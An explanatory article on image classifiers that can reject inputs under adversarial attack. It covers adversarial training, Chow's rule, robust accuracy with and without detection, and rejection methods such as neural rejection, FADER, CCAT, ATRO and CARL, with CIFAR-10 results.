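# Rejecting adversarial examples: robustness, clean accuracy and fairness between groups

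## What does it mean for a classifier to reject an input?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, has ten labels, including "cat", "truck" and "horse". An ordinary classifier always picks one of the ten, even for a picture of static. A classifier with a reject option can also output ⊥, which means that it gives no label. Depending on the system, a person may then look at the picture, a slower model may take over, or the user may have to try again.

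Statisticians were studying the reject option by the 1950s as a way to handle ambiguous inputs. Machine learning researchers later applied it to deliberately altered inputs.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Researchers first found them in neural networks more than a decade ago. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision, since the changes that fool a network usually do not fool a person.

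Given an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Two measures of size are common. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every color value in the image by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Its usual budget on the same images is 0.5, and it lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, explains that the field picks these limits so that the true label should stay the same for any change within them.

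A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) makes the usual distinction between a black-box attacker, who typically sees only the model's outputs, and a white-box attacker, who has full access to its internals. White-box access lets the attacker compute which direction of change in each pixel value increases the model's error. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a small random change, then repeatedly moves every pixel value one small step in the harmful direction and cuts back any change that exceeds the allowed limit. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how that defense works, including any rejection rule.

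Adversarial training turns the same procedure into a defense. The developer attacks the training images and trains the model to give the attacked versions their correct labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

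Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the training loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause, and the developer chooses θ to minimize it. With the usual ten attack steps per image, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a regular one.

### How far classifiers get without rejection

The main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers is RobustBench. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, three white-box and one black-box. Each attack runs only on images on which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust if all four fail. The reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a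 better attack might succeed where these failed.

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ budget of 8/255 labeled 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained it with 300 million synthetic images. A network with ordinary training scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2018 paper behind much of today's adversarial training, scored 44.04% under attack. Older papers on rejection give lower figures for the state of the art. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that exceeding 67% was difficult even for the best models, but that number is now out of date.

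Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because another attack may lower it further. For example, a variant of the top model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports it as the most robust model on that basis. When RobustBench also ran a gradient attack adapted to the variant's extra component, accuracy fell to 73.10%.

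Robust training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with the best standard classifiers and found that the 98 CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ budget averaged 87.49% on clean images, against 99.5% for the best standard model. Part of that gap exists because some of the robust models use older or smaller architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust model with a standard one of the same or a closely related architecture, the average loss fell from about 12 percentage points to about 7.6.

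Out of every 100 test images, the best robust model labels about 74 correctly whatever the attacker does, and about 6 incorrectly even without an attacker. It labels the remaining 20 or so correctly when they are clean, but an attacker can turn them into errors. Rejection is attractive because of these images. If the model could return ⊥ for the attacked versions, it would only have to detect that it should reject them, not find the correct label.

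More computing power looks like a poor way to correct those 20. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. Their curves also level off near 90%. People tested on the attacked images also scored near 90%, because in roughly one case in ten the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. This undercuts the assumption that no attack within the budget changes the true label. It also gives a separate reason to want a reject option, because ⊥ is arguably the most sensible answer to such a picture, even though plain robust accuracy counts every answer except the old label as an error. The human study was small, so the 10% is a rough figure.

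### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 began the study of when a classifier should reject an input based on its confidence, and explored the trade-off between errors and rejections, according to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025).

Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability of the most likely label for an input. Giving that label has an expected loss of 1 − p, because it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Rejecting the input has a lower expected loss when c < 1 − p. Under Chow's rule, the classifier therefore rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label is below 1 − c.

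If a rejection is penalized a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when its most likely label has a probability of at least 90%. If a rejection is penalized half as much, 50% is enough. With ten labels, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 10%, so the classifier never rejects an input once the penalty for a rejection reaches 90% of the penalty for an error.

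The derivation is sound, but it needs the true probability p, and a neural network supplies only a score between 0 and 1 that may not match p. Mao describes a 2016 argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a threshold on confidence is generally suboptimal unless the underlying predictor is the best possible one. The mismatch is large for adversarially trained networks. Croce and colleagues found these models significantly underconfident, and Salvatore and colleagues put their typical confidence on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly at 60 to 70%, against 95% or more for many standard networks. A threshold of 0.9 that rejects few of a standard network's answers would therefore reject a robust network's typical correct answer. Instead of applying the threshold 1 − c directly to the scores, developers have to correct the scores first or choose the threshold on held-out data.

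An attacker makes things worse by manipulating the score too. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise a network's confidence in a chosen class. The resulting pictures still look like noise, but the network assigns them to the class with more than 90% confidence. Chow's rule with c = 0.1, applied to the network's own scores, would therefore accept them all. There are many such pictures. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of the class vary in about 10 by the same measure.

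### Measuring a classifier that can say nothing

When a classifier can output ⊥, "accuracy" can mean several things, and papers on rejection do not all report the same one. The definitions here for cases with an attacker follow *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022).

Four measures need no attacker:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A rejection counts as an error.
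- The false rejection rate is the share of unmodified inputs that it rejects.
- Coverage is the share of inputs on which it gives a label. On unmodified inputs, that is 1 minus the false rejection rate.
- The error rate among labeled inputs is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of labels given. Work on selective classification, which studies the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, often reports this one.

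With an attacker, write x′ for any version of x within distance ε, x itself included. The robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one such version gets anything other than the correct label:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\ne y\}\Big]$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and the maximum means that the attacker chooses x′. Since ⊥ is not the correct label, a rejection counts as an error here. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this quantity.

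The robust error with detection treats rejection more kindly:

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

To succeed on an input, the classifier must label the clean version correctly and must either correctly label or reject every attacked version. Robust accuracy with detection is again 1 minus the error. Under Tramèr's definition, a classifier that rejects everything scores zero because it never labels the clean version correctly. Without that condition, it would get a perfect score.

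Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 clean inputs, labels 900 correctly, labels 60 wrongly and rejects 40. An attacker then tries to modify the 900 correct ones. For 500 of them, the attacker can find a version that gets a wrong label. For another 250, the attacker can force a rejection but not a wrong label. The remaining 150 keep their correct label whatever the attacker does.

| Measure | Count | Result |
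|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Coverage (clean inputs) | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
| Error rate among labeled inputs | 60 of 960 | 6.25% |
| Robust accuracy | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Robust accuracy with detection | 150 + 250 of 1,000 | 40% |

The 100 inputs that went wrong before any attack count as failures in both of the last two rows, even if the classifier rejects every altered version of them. The difference between 15% and 40% comes entirely from the 250 inputs for which the worst outcome of an attack is rejection. For any classifier, robust accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy with detection, which cannot exceed clean accuracy. If the classifier never rejects, the two robust measures are equal.

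With Chow's cost set to c = 0.1, the 40 rejections count as much as 4 errors. They were worth making if the classifier would have mislabeled more than 4 of those 40 inputs.

Both robust figures depend on the attack used to measure them. To succeed against a classifier with a reject option, an attack has to cause a wrong label and also avoid rejection. An attack that ignores the rejection rule may well succeed on far fewer than 500 inputs, and the same classifier would then score much better than 40%.

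### Which measure for which use

Robust accuracy suits a system that has to act on every input and can't ask a human for help. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects a speed-limit sign, where the system may not know how to react and may need a human to step in. They also point out that rejecting the sign is often much safer than misreading it, but rejection still has drawbacks. In the worked example, an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering can succeed on at least 250 of the 900 inputs, and only robust accuracy counts those as failures.

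Robust accuracy with detection is the better choice when a wrong label does much more harm than a rejection. For example, if an automatic identity check at a staffed desk rejects a photograph, a clerk looks at it. However, the measure does not penalize rejecting an attacked input, even when the perturbation is tiny, so Chen and colleagues propose a rejection penalty that shrinks as the perturbation grows.

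The false rejection rate and coverage matter when nobody is attacking the classifier. A false rejection rate of 4% on 10,000 photographs leaves 400 for the clerk to handle. People who rely on the labels can use the error rate among labeled inputs to judge how far to trust them, but this rate should always be reported with coverage, because a classifier can lower it by labeling only the easiest inputs.

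A paper's robust accuracy with detection is also not comparable to the leaderboard's 73.71%. A model reported at 80% with detection may have a robust accuracy of 30% without it. RobustBench, as Croce and colleagues set it up, accepts classifiers that produce a score for each label and has no separate rejection output ⊥. Tramèr observed in 2022 that detection defenses lacked the benchmarks and long-standing baselines that existed for robust classifiers.

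### Group gaps

Every measure so far is an average over all inputs. A group gap is the largest difference between any two groups on one stated measure. The groups may be classes of object, such as cats and trucks, or groups of people, such as speakers with different accents. Speech recognition needs some measures of its own, because a transcript is not a single label from a list.

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 clean inputs come from group A and 200 from group B. In group A the classifier labels 720 correctly and 56 wrongly and rejects 24. In group B it labels 180 correctly and 4 wrongly and rejects 16. The totals are still 900, 60 and 40. Clean accuracy is 90% in both groups, but the false rejection rate is 3% in group A and 8% in group B, while the rate of wrong labels is 7% in group A and 2% in group B. Whether this is unfair to B or to A depends on whether false rejections or wrong labels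 do more harm, so a claim about fairness has to specify the measure used.

The overall false rejection rate hides differences between groups because it weights each group by its size. A rate of 4% over 1,000 inputs means 40 false rejections, all of which could be in the same group. In a group of 200 that would be a rate of 20%, and in a group of 50 it would be 80%. Differences are also harder to measure in small groups, since a single rejection in a group of 50 moves its rate by 2 percentage points.

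## How does a classifier decide which inputs to reject?

The rule a classifier uses to reject an input, or return ⊥, affects its clean accuracy, its coverage and the gaps between groups. Under most rules, the classifier computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score is below a threshold. The score may be the network's confidence in its answer, a measure of how close the input is to the training data or to the boundary between two labels, or the output of a function trained to produce the score. Randomized smoothing instead counts the labels the classifier gives to many noisy copies of the input.

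Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, argue that a classifier should reject the inputs it will mislabel, whether or not anyone attacked them. Much of the early work tried to reject every attacked input, which makes sense for a network with ordinary training because it mislabels nearly all of them. But an adversarially trained network labels more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and rejecting those would discard correct answers.

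### Confidence thresholds

The simplest method, Chow's rule, rejects an input when the network's confidence is below a threshold τ. It needs no retraining or extra computation, since the network already produces the probabilities. Developers usually choose τ using correctly labeled images. Pang and colleagues set it so that the rule rejects at most 5% of them.

One experiment applied a rejection threshold to ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the network correctly labeled 95.36% of all clean images and 98.40% of the ones it accepted. An attack using ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD-10) reduced accuracy to 0.22% on all images and 0.18% on the accepted ones. Accuracy was slightly lower on the accepted images because the threshold rejected the few correct answers at a higher rate than the wrong ones.

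An attack can get past a confidence threshold even if it wasn't designed to. The training loss for an image is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true label, so the attack lowers p_y by raising the loss. The probabilities add up to 1, so the other labels gain whatever the true label loses. In a network with ordinary training, most of this probability tends to go to a single wrong label. A photograph classified as "cat" with 95% probability may end up classified as "dog" with 97%.

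An attacker who knows about the confidence threshold can directly raise the probability that the network assigns to a wrong label. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) tested this attack on a normally trained network, with a threshold that rejected at most 1% of the clean images that the network classified correctly. The L∞ budget was 0.03, slightly less than the usual 8/255. Every attacked CIFAR-10 test image that got past the threshold received a wrong label.

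Adversarial training makes confidence only somewhat more informative. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues report 53.58% accuracy on all images under PGD-10 and 57.23% on those that passed the threshold. At these rates, the network would label about 536 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and 464 wrongly. If the threshold rejects exactly 5% of the correct answers, it rejects about 27 correct answers and 84 wrong ones, and accepts the remaining 380 or so wrong answers.

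The 57.23% counts only the inputs that the classifier labeled, so it is neither robust accuracy nor robust accuracy with detection.

### Distance from the training data

A network can assign high confidence to an input that looks nothing like its training images, so other rules measure how far the input is from those images. They compare representations, the lists of numbers that one of the network's layers computes from each image. Images of the same class tend to have similar representations in the later layers. Comparing raw pixels would be of little use, because two photographs of the same cat can differ in almost every pixel.

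Melis and colleagues proposed neural rejection in 2017, in a paper about the vision of the iCub humanoid robot. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, and Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2022), in *FADER*, both describe the method, which leaves the original network unchanged:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the representation z that its last layer computes for each, before the final probabilities.
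2. Train a support vector machine (SVM) to predict the label from z. An SVM is an older kind of classifier that keeps some of the training examples, called support vectors, and compares each new input with them.
3. For a new image, compute z and a score for each class. Give the label with the highest score if that score is above a threshold θ, and otherwise reject the image.

The comparison uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which turns a distance into a similarity between 0 and 1. The score for class k is

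$$s_k(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{k,i}\,\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\|z-z_i\|^2\big)+b_k$$

Here z₁ to zₙ are the representations of the support vectors, and training sets the weights α and the constant b. The number γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Crecchi and colleagues used γ = 0.01 for the last layer on CIFAR-10. With this value, a support vector's similarity to the new image is 0.78 at distance 5, 0.02 at distance 20, and about 0.0001 at distance 30. When an image is far from all the support vectors, every term in the sum is close to zero, so the score is close to b. If θ is above the b of every class, the classifier rejects anything that lies far enough from the training data. With an ordinary final layer, confidence can keep growing as the input moves away from the training data.

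An attack moves an image's representation from one class toward another. A small change to the image puts the representation in the sparsely populated space between the classes, and the classifier rejects the image. A larger change puts it among the training examples of the wrong class, where the SVM gives that class a high score. Sotgiu and colleagues observed that the rejection rate first rose with the size of the change, and then detection failed because the attacked images had become indistinguishable from the rest of the training data. They note that in the last layer this can happen even with small changes to the image.

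Sotgiu and colleagues proposed deep neural rejection, which uses three layers of the network instead of one, because an attack that produces the representation of a dog in the last layer may still produce an unusual representation in an earlier one. Each layer has its own SVM with ten class scores, so an image yields 30 scores in total. A fourth SVM, the combiner, computes the final ten scores from these, and the threshold applies to the final scores. SVMs tend to score the images they were trained on too well. To keep the combiner from relying on such scores, Sotgiu and colleagues split the training data into three parts, trained the layer SVMs on two parts at a time, and gave the combiner their scores for the remaining part.

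θ was set so that each method rejected 10% of clean images, and each method was attacked with knowledge of its rejection rule. Deep neural rejection did slightly better than neural rejection. It rejected fewer attacked CIFAR-10 images over much of the range, but it more often labeled the ones it accepted correctly.

This makes the classifier slower, because an SVM may keep a large part of its training set as support vectors and compares every new image with each of them. On CIFAR-10, Crecchi and colleagues counted 5,257 support vectors for neural rejection and 25,555 for deep neural rejection. Their method, FADER, replaces each SVM with a small RBF network. The formula is almost the same, but the reference points no longer have to be training images. The developer fixes their number before training, which then sets each point's position, weight and γ. On CIFAR-10, 100 reference points were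 enough for neural rejection and 1,000 for deep neural rejection. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the number of reference points fell by a factor of 82.

The gain in speed was much smaller, between 1.17 and 3.46 times. The original network took 1.2 seconds to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. FADER cut the time for neural rejection from 2.6 seconds to 1.3, which is close to the minimum because the network still has to run. It cut the time for deep neural rejection from 16.9 seconds to 4.9. The networks ran on a graphics card and the detectors on an ordinary processor, so the ratios would differ on other hardware.

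Crecchi and colleagues tested these methods with two attacks that took the rejection rule into account. They counted the classifier as successful on an attacked image if it rejected the image or gave the true label. The table gives results for the stronger attack in each case. The last row is calculated for comparison, assuming the unprotected network rejects 10% of images at random.

| Classifier | MNIST digits (L2 budget 1.5) | CIFAR-10 (L2 budget 0.2) | ImageNet subset (L2 budget 1.0) |
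|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected network | 20% | 38% | 23% |
| Neural rejection | 60% | 43% | 41% |
| Neural rejection with FADER | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| Deep neural rejection | 71% | 53% | 55% |
| Deep neural rejection with FADER | 62% | 40% | 55% |
| Unprotected, rejecting 10% at random | 28% | 44% | 31% |

On handwritten digits and the ImageNet subset, all four detectors clearly beat random rejection. On CIFAR-10, only deep neural rejection does, even though the budget is less than half the usual 0.5. Its 53% is also doubtful, because the result depends heavily on how well the attack searches. The other attack left the same classifier at 95%, and a better attack might lower the figure further. Crecchi and colleagues describe FADER's robustness as comparable to that of the original detectors. That fits neural rejection better than deep neural rejection, which lost 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10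 and 9 on digits.

Measuring how far an input lies from the training examples adds little when the network is already robust. Pang and colleagues combined an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with kernel density estimation, which measures how densely training examples surround an input's representation. This combination correctly classified 53.12% of the attacked images it accepted, compared with 57.30% for a plain confidence threshold.

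### Training confidence to fall under attack

Confidence fails as a signal because ordinary training does nothing to make it low on attacked images. Standard adversarial training even encourages high confidence, since it trains the network to assign high probability to the true label of an attacked image. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the method of Stutz and colleagues, trains the network to have low confidence on attacked images, so that a confidence threshold can reject them.

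In each training step, the developer leaves half of the images clean and attacks the other half. The attack looks for the change δ that gives some wrong label the highest possible probability:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\; f_k(x+\delta)$$

f_k is the probability the network assigns to label k. A threshold has to withstand this attack, because a wrong label is harmful only if its probability is high enough for the classifier to accept it.

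The network then learns to match a target ỹ, a list of probabilities that mixes the true label with the uniform distribution over all K labels:

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

With no change to the input, λ is 1 and the target is onehot(y), which puts all the probability on the true label. At the full budget, λ is 0 and all labels have the same target probability. The exponent ρ sets how steeply the true label's target falls in between, and Stutz and colleagues chose a very steep ρ = 10. With ten labels, a change of one twentieth of the budget gives the true label a target of 64%. At one tenth of the budget the target is 41%, and at half the budget it is 10.1%, barely above the 10% of a blind guess. One tenth of their budget is less than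 one step on the 0-to-255 color scale, so CCAT can lead a classifier to reject images with changes that nobody would notice.

The steep fall in confidence is meant to help the network reject attacks it wasn't trained on. Standard adversarial training teaches a network to be highly confident up to the edge of the budget but doesn't constrain it beyond that, so attackers often find errors just outside. A network trained with CCAT already gives near-uniform probabilities at the edge, and Stutz and colleagues expected it to continue doing so for larger changes and other types of attack. Uniform probabilities are a more sensible default for an unfamiliar image than high confidence in one label.

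They also give a small example in which standard adversarial training has to fail. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, 0 and ε, with different labels. An allowed perturbation can turn either input into the other, so this method trains the network to give both labels with high confidence at both points. At best, the network gives both inputs the more common label and gets the rarer input wrong. CCAT avoids this conflict if λ(ε) is small enough, and under the formula above it is 0, so the network can label both clean points correctly.

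The experiments supported the prediction about other types of attack, with exceptions. Stutz and colleagues trained only on L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03 and set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They then measured the error rate among images that the attacker could get accepted. For L2 attacks with a budget of 2 on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 52.2% with CCAT and 98.4% with adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked images. For attacks that could change only ten pixels, but by any amount, it was 23.0% with CCAT and 74.4% with adversarial training. Among accepted clean images, it was 6.7% with CCAT and 15.5% with adversarial training.

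On CIFAR-10, CCAT did worse than adversarial training against the L∞ attacks it had been trained on, with an error of 68.4% against 62.7%. When the maximum perturbation size was doubled, both methods had errors above 92%. CCAT's low confidence on adversarial examples therefore carried over to perturbations measured in other ways, but hardly to larger L∞ perturbations. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, CCAT did better than adversarial training at both L∞ sizes.

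CCAT takes more effort to attack than a normal robust network, so its error rates are less certain. On SVHN, the most successful single attack run caused an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst case for each image across all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. When Pang and colleagues later tested CCAT on CIFAR-10 with an attack that aims at several wrong labels in turn, accuracy on accepted images was 34.21%, compared with 51.68% under a more standard attack.

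### Learning a separate rejection function

A confidence threshold always bases rejection on the label probabilities. Adversarial training with a rejection option (*ATRO*; Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) instead trains a separate rejection function r at the same time as the classifier f. The basic version has two labels, −1 and +1. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the system rejects x when r(x) is zero or below.

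The loss is the one behind Chow's rule, with a fixed cost c for a rejection. Kato and colleagues require c to be below 1/2, because with two labels even a random guess is right half the time, and a rejection that costs more than that is never worthwhile. They then let the attacker choose the worst version of the input:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{y f(x')\le 0\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x')>0\}+c\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x')\le 0\}\Big)$$

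An attacker gains 1 by making the system accept and misclassify an input, or c if they can only force a rejection. In robust accuracy with detection, by contrast, rejecting an attacked input carries no penalty. When c is close to 1/2, ATRO also trains the system to resist forced rejections.

Gradient-based training can't use this loss directly, since it is made of steps and stays flat between them. Kato and colleagues replace it with a smoother upper bound that earlier work on rejection had used:

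$$\max\Big(1+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(r(x)-y f(x)\big),\;\; c\big(1-\beta r(x)\big),\;\; 0\Big)$$

The first term grows when r accepts an input but f gives its true label a low score. The second grows as r falls toward rejection, and it is multiplied by c because a rejection is penalized less than an error. The positive constants α and β set how steep the two penalties are. For linear models, Kato and colleagues calculate the worst attack exactly and prove a bound on how far the loss on new data can exceed the loss on the training data. They don't prove one for neural networks, because nobody can compute the worst attack exactly without restricting the network's design.

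In principle, a separate function can reject inputs that no confidence threshold would catch, but ATRO did badly when Pang and colleagues tested it on the ten labels of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on accepted images was 73.42% on clean inputs and 36.04% under attack, far below that of a plain threshold on an adversarially trained network. The extension from two labels to ten may be part of the problem. Kato and colleagues say it requires heuristics, because with more labels it is hard to define a rejection function and keep the loss calibrated. A smooth loss is calibrated if minimizing it also leads to the best decisions under the original loss.

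Mao's 2025 work on abstention gives loss functions for training a classifier and a rejector together on any number of labels. These losses have consistency guarantees, which are stronger than calibration guarantees. The work covers only ordinary inputs, so it doesn't establish that the losses would work against an attacker.

### Distance from the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of points where a classifier's predicted label changes. Most attacked images barely cross it, while clean images of a robust classifier usually lie further away. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, take an adversarially trained classifier and make it reject every input within a distance γ* of the boundary.

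They can state exactly what this rule does to clean inputs, and put a limit on what an attacker can do. Give each clean input a signed margin, which is its distance to the boundary if the classifier labels it correctly and minus that distance if not. Let F(t) be the share of clean inputs with a signed margin below t. Then

$$\text{clean error}=F(\gamma^*),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le F(\varepsilon-\gamma^*)$$

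Clean error counts rejected inputs as errors. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter so that the classifier accepts them with a wrong label. The altered input must lie more than γ* beyond the boundary on the wrong side, so its signed margin is below −γ*. The attacker can move an input by at most ε, which changes its signed margin by at most ε. The clean input must therefore have had a signed margin below ε − γ*.

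When γ* equals ε, the clean error is F(ε), the robust error of the original classifier, and the adversarial error is at most F(0), the original classifier's clean error. Laidlaw and Feizi measured a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. Their original classifier had a clean error of 22.9% and an adversarial error of 50.9%. With γ* at the full budget of 8/255, clean error rose to 50.3%, nearly all of it from rejections, and adversarial error fell to 11.7%. At half the budget, clean error was 37.1% and adversarial error was 29.2%.

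The rule is also slow, because the system has to run a whole attack on every input. Nobody can compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary of a large neural network, so the system instead searches for a change of size at most γ* that alters the label. If it finds one, it rejects the input. If the attack misses a nearby boundary, the system accepts an input that it should have rejected.

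Laidlaw and Feizi's second method, combined abstention robustness learning (CARL), avoids this by learning where to abstain. The network gets an extra output a for "abstain" beside the ordinary labels. On clean images, training rewards only the true label. On attacked images it accepts either the true label or a. One of their two losses for attacked images is

$$\ell(\tilde x,y)=-\log\big(p_y(\tilde x)+p_a(\tilde x)\big)$$

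This is close to zero when the true label and "abstain" together have nearly all the probability, however it is divided between them. A weight λ, unrelated to the λ in CCAT, sets how much attacked images count. A higher λ leads to fewer accepted errors and more rejections of clean images.

The training attack has to change too, because causing a rejection no longer helps the attacker. The attack must now raise a wrong label's score above the scores of both the true label and the rejection option, a. Maximizing the new loss directly worked poorly, and a network trained against one version of the attack tended to be weak against another, so Laidlaw and Feizi chose between attacks at random during training.

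CARL did somewhat better than the distance rule on CIFAR-10. One version labeled 64.4% of clean images correctly, rejected 34.3% and mislabeled 1.3%, with an adversarial error of 28.2%. The distance rule with γ* at half the budget labeled 62.9% correctly, rejected 30.1% and mislabeled 7.0%, with an adversarial error of 29.2%. CARL achieved this against six attacks combined and needs only one ordinary run of the network per image. But a system that rejects about a third of clean images has limited uses. In most versions, the networks also rejected nearly all images of pure noise, although they had not been trained to.

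### Confidence and the probability of the true label

The confidence threshold discussed above let through about 380 of the adversarially trained network's 464 errors. Pang and colleagues asked how much better a threshold would do if it used the probability of the true label, p_y, instead of the highest probability, p_max. The two are equal when the network is right, but p_y is smaller, often much smaller, when it is wrong.

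| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD-10 attack | All images | Threshold on p_max | Threshold on p_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

If a threshold on p_y also rejected exactly 5% of the correct answers, it would catch about 400 of the 464 errors instead of 84.

In theory, using p_max and p_y together perfectly separates correct predictions from wrong ones. When p_max is above 1/2, a correct prediction has p_y equal to p_max, so p_y is also above 1/2. If the prediction is wrong, the true label's probability, p_y, is at most 1 − p_max, which is below 1/2. Rejecting every input for which either value is 1/2 or lower therefore leaves only correct predictions. The proof relies only on probabilities adding up to 1, so it holds for any network and any attack.

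Computing p_y requires the true label, which isn't available when the classifier is in use. The 88.75% is therefore an upper limit that assumes p_y is known exactly. In practice, performance depends on how well a network can estimate p_y from the image alone.

Pang and colleagues add a small network that takes the classifier's internal representation and produces a number A between 0 and 1. They multiply A by p_max, the classifier's highest probability for any label, to estimate p_y, its probability for the true label. They call this estimate rectified confidence. The ideal A is p_y / p_max, which is 1 when the classifier's label is correct and less than 1 when it is wrong. If an attacked cat picture gets 70% for "dog" and 20% for "cat", the ideal A is 2/7 and the estimate is 20%. The developer trains the classifier and the small network on attacked images whose true labels are known.

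A slightly wrong A still allows a separation if the confidence threshold is higher. Suppose A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, with ξ between 0 and 1, and accept only inputs for which

$$p_{\max}>\frac{1}{2-\xi}$$

When the confidence p_max is above 1/(2 − ξ), or about 0.56 for ξ = 0.2, the estimate is above 1/2 for a correct label and below 1/2 for a wrong one. If the label is correct, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so the estimate is more than (1 − ξ/2)/(2 − ξ), which equals 1/2. If the label is wrong, the estimate is at most p_y + p_max·ξ/2. Since p_y is at most 1 − p_max, this is no more than 1 − p_max(1 − ξ/2), which is below 1/2.

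The theorem doesn't establish how often A is accurate enough. Nobody can check ξ for a new image, because that requires the true label, and an attacker can search for images on which A is badly wrong. Pang and colleagues argue that learning A to within ξ = 0.1 resembles a classification problem with 20 labels. From typical accuracies with 10 and 100 labels, they guess that A would be this accurate on 70 to 90% of test images. The analogy is rough, and it doesn't cover the harder task of keeping A accurate for every change within the budget.

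Against a stronger attack with 100 steps and ten restarts, the learned estimate raised accuracy on accepted images only slightly, from 57.30% to 58.21%, and from 57.62% to 58.52% with another form of adversarial training. Both results are far below 88.75%, so almost all of the benefit of p_y disappeared when the network had to estimate it.

Part of the remaining gap depends on temperature, a number that divides the network's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities. A lower temperature makes the probabilities more extreme without changing the predicted label, so more images pass the confidence threshold. This helps adversarially trained networks, which typically have low confidence. Training the estimate at a temperature of 1/4 raised accuracy on accepted PGD-10 images from 58.39% to 60.63%, with almost no loss on clean images. At 1/16, accuracy fell on both PGD-10 and clean images.

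### The methods side by side

The plain threshold goes back to Chow, and the other methods date from 2017 to 2022. The computation times are from Crecchi and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 and are relative to the unprotected network.

| Method | Signal for rejection | Retrain the network? | Extra computation per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Highest label probability | No | None |
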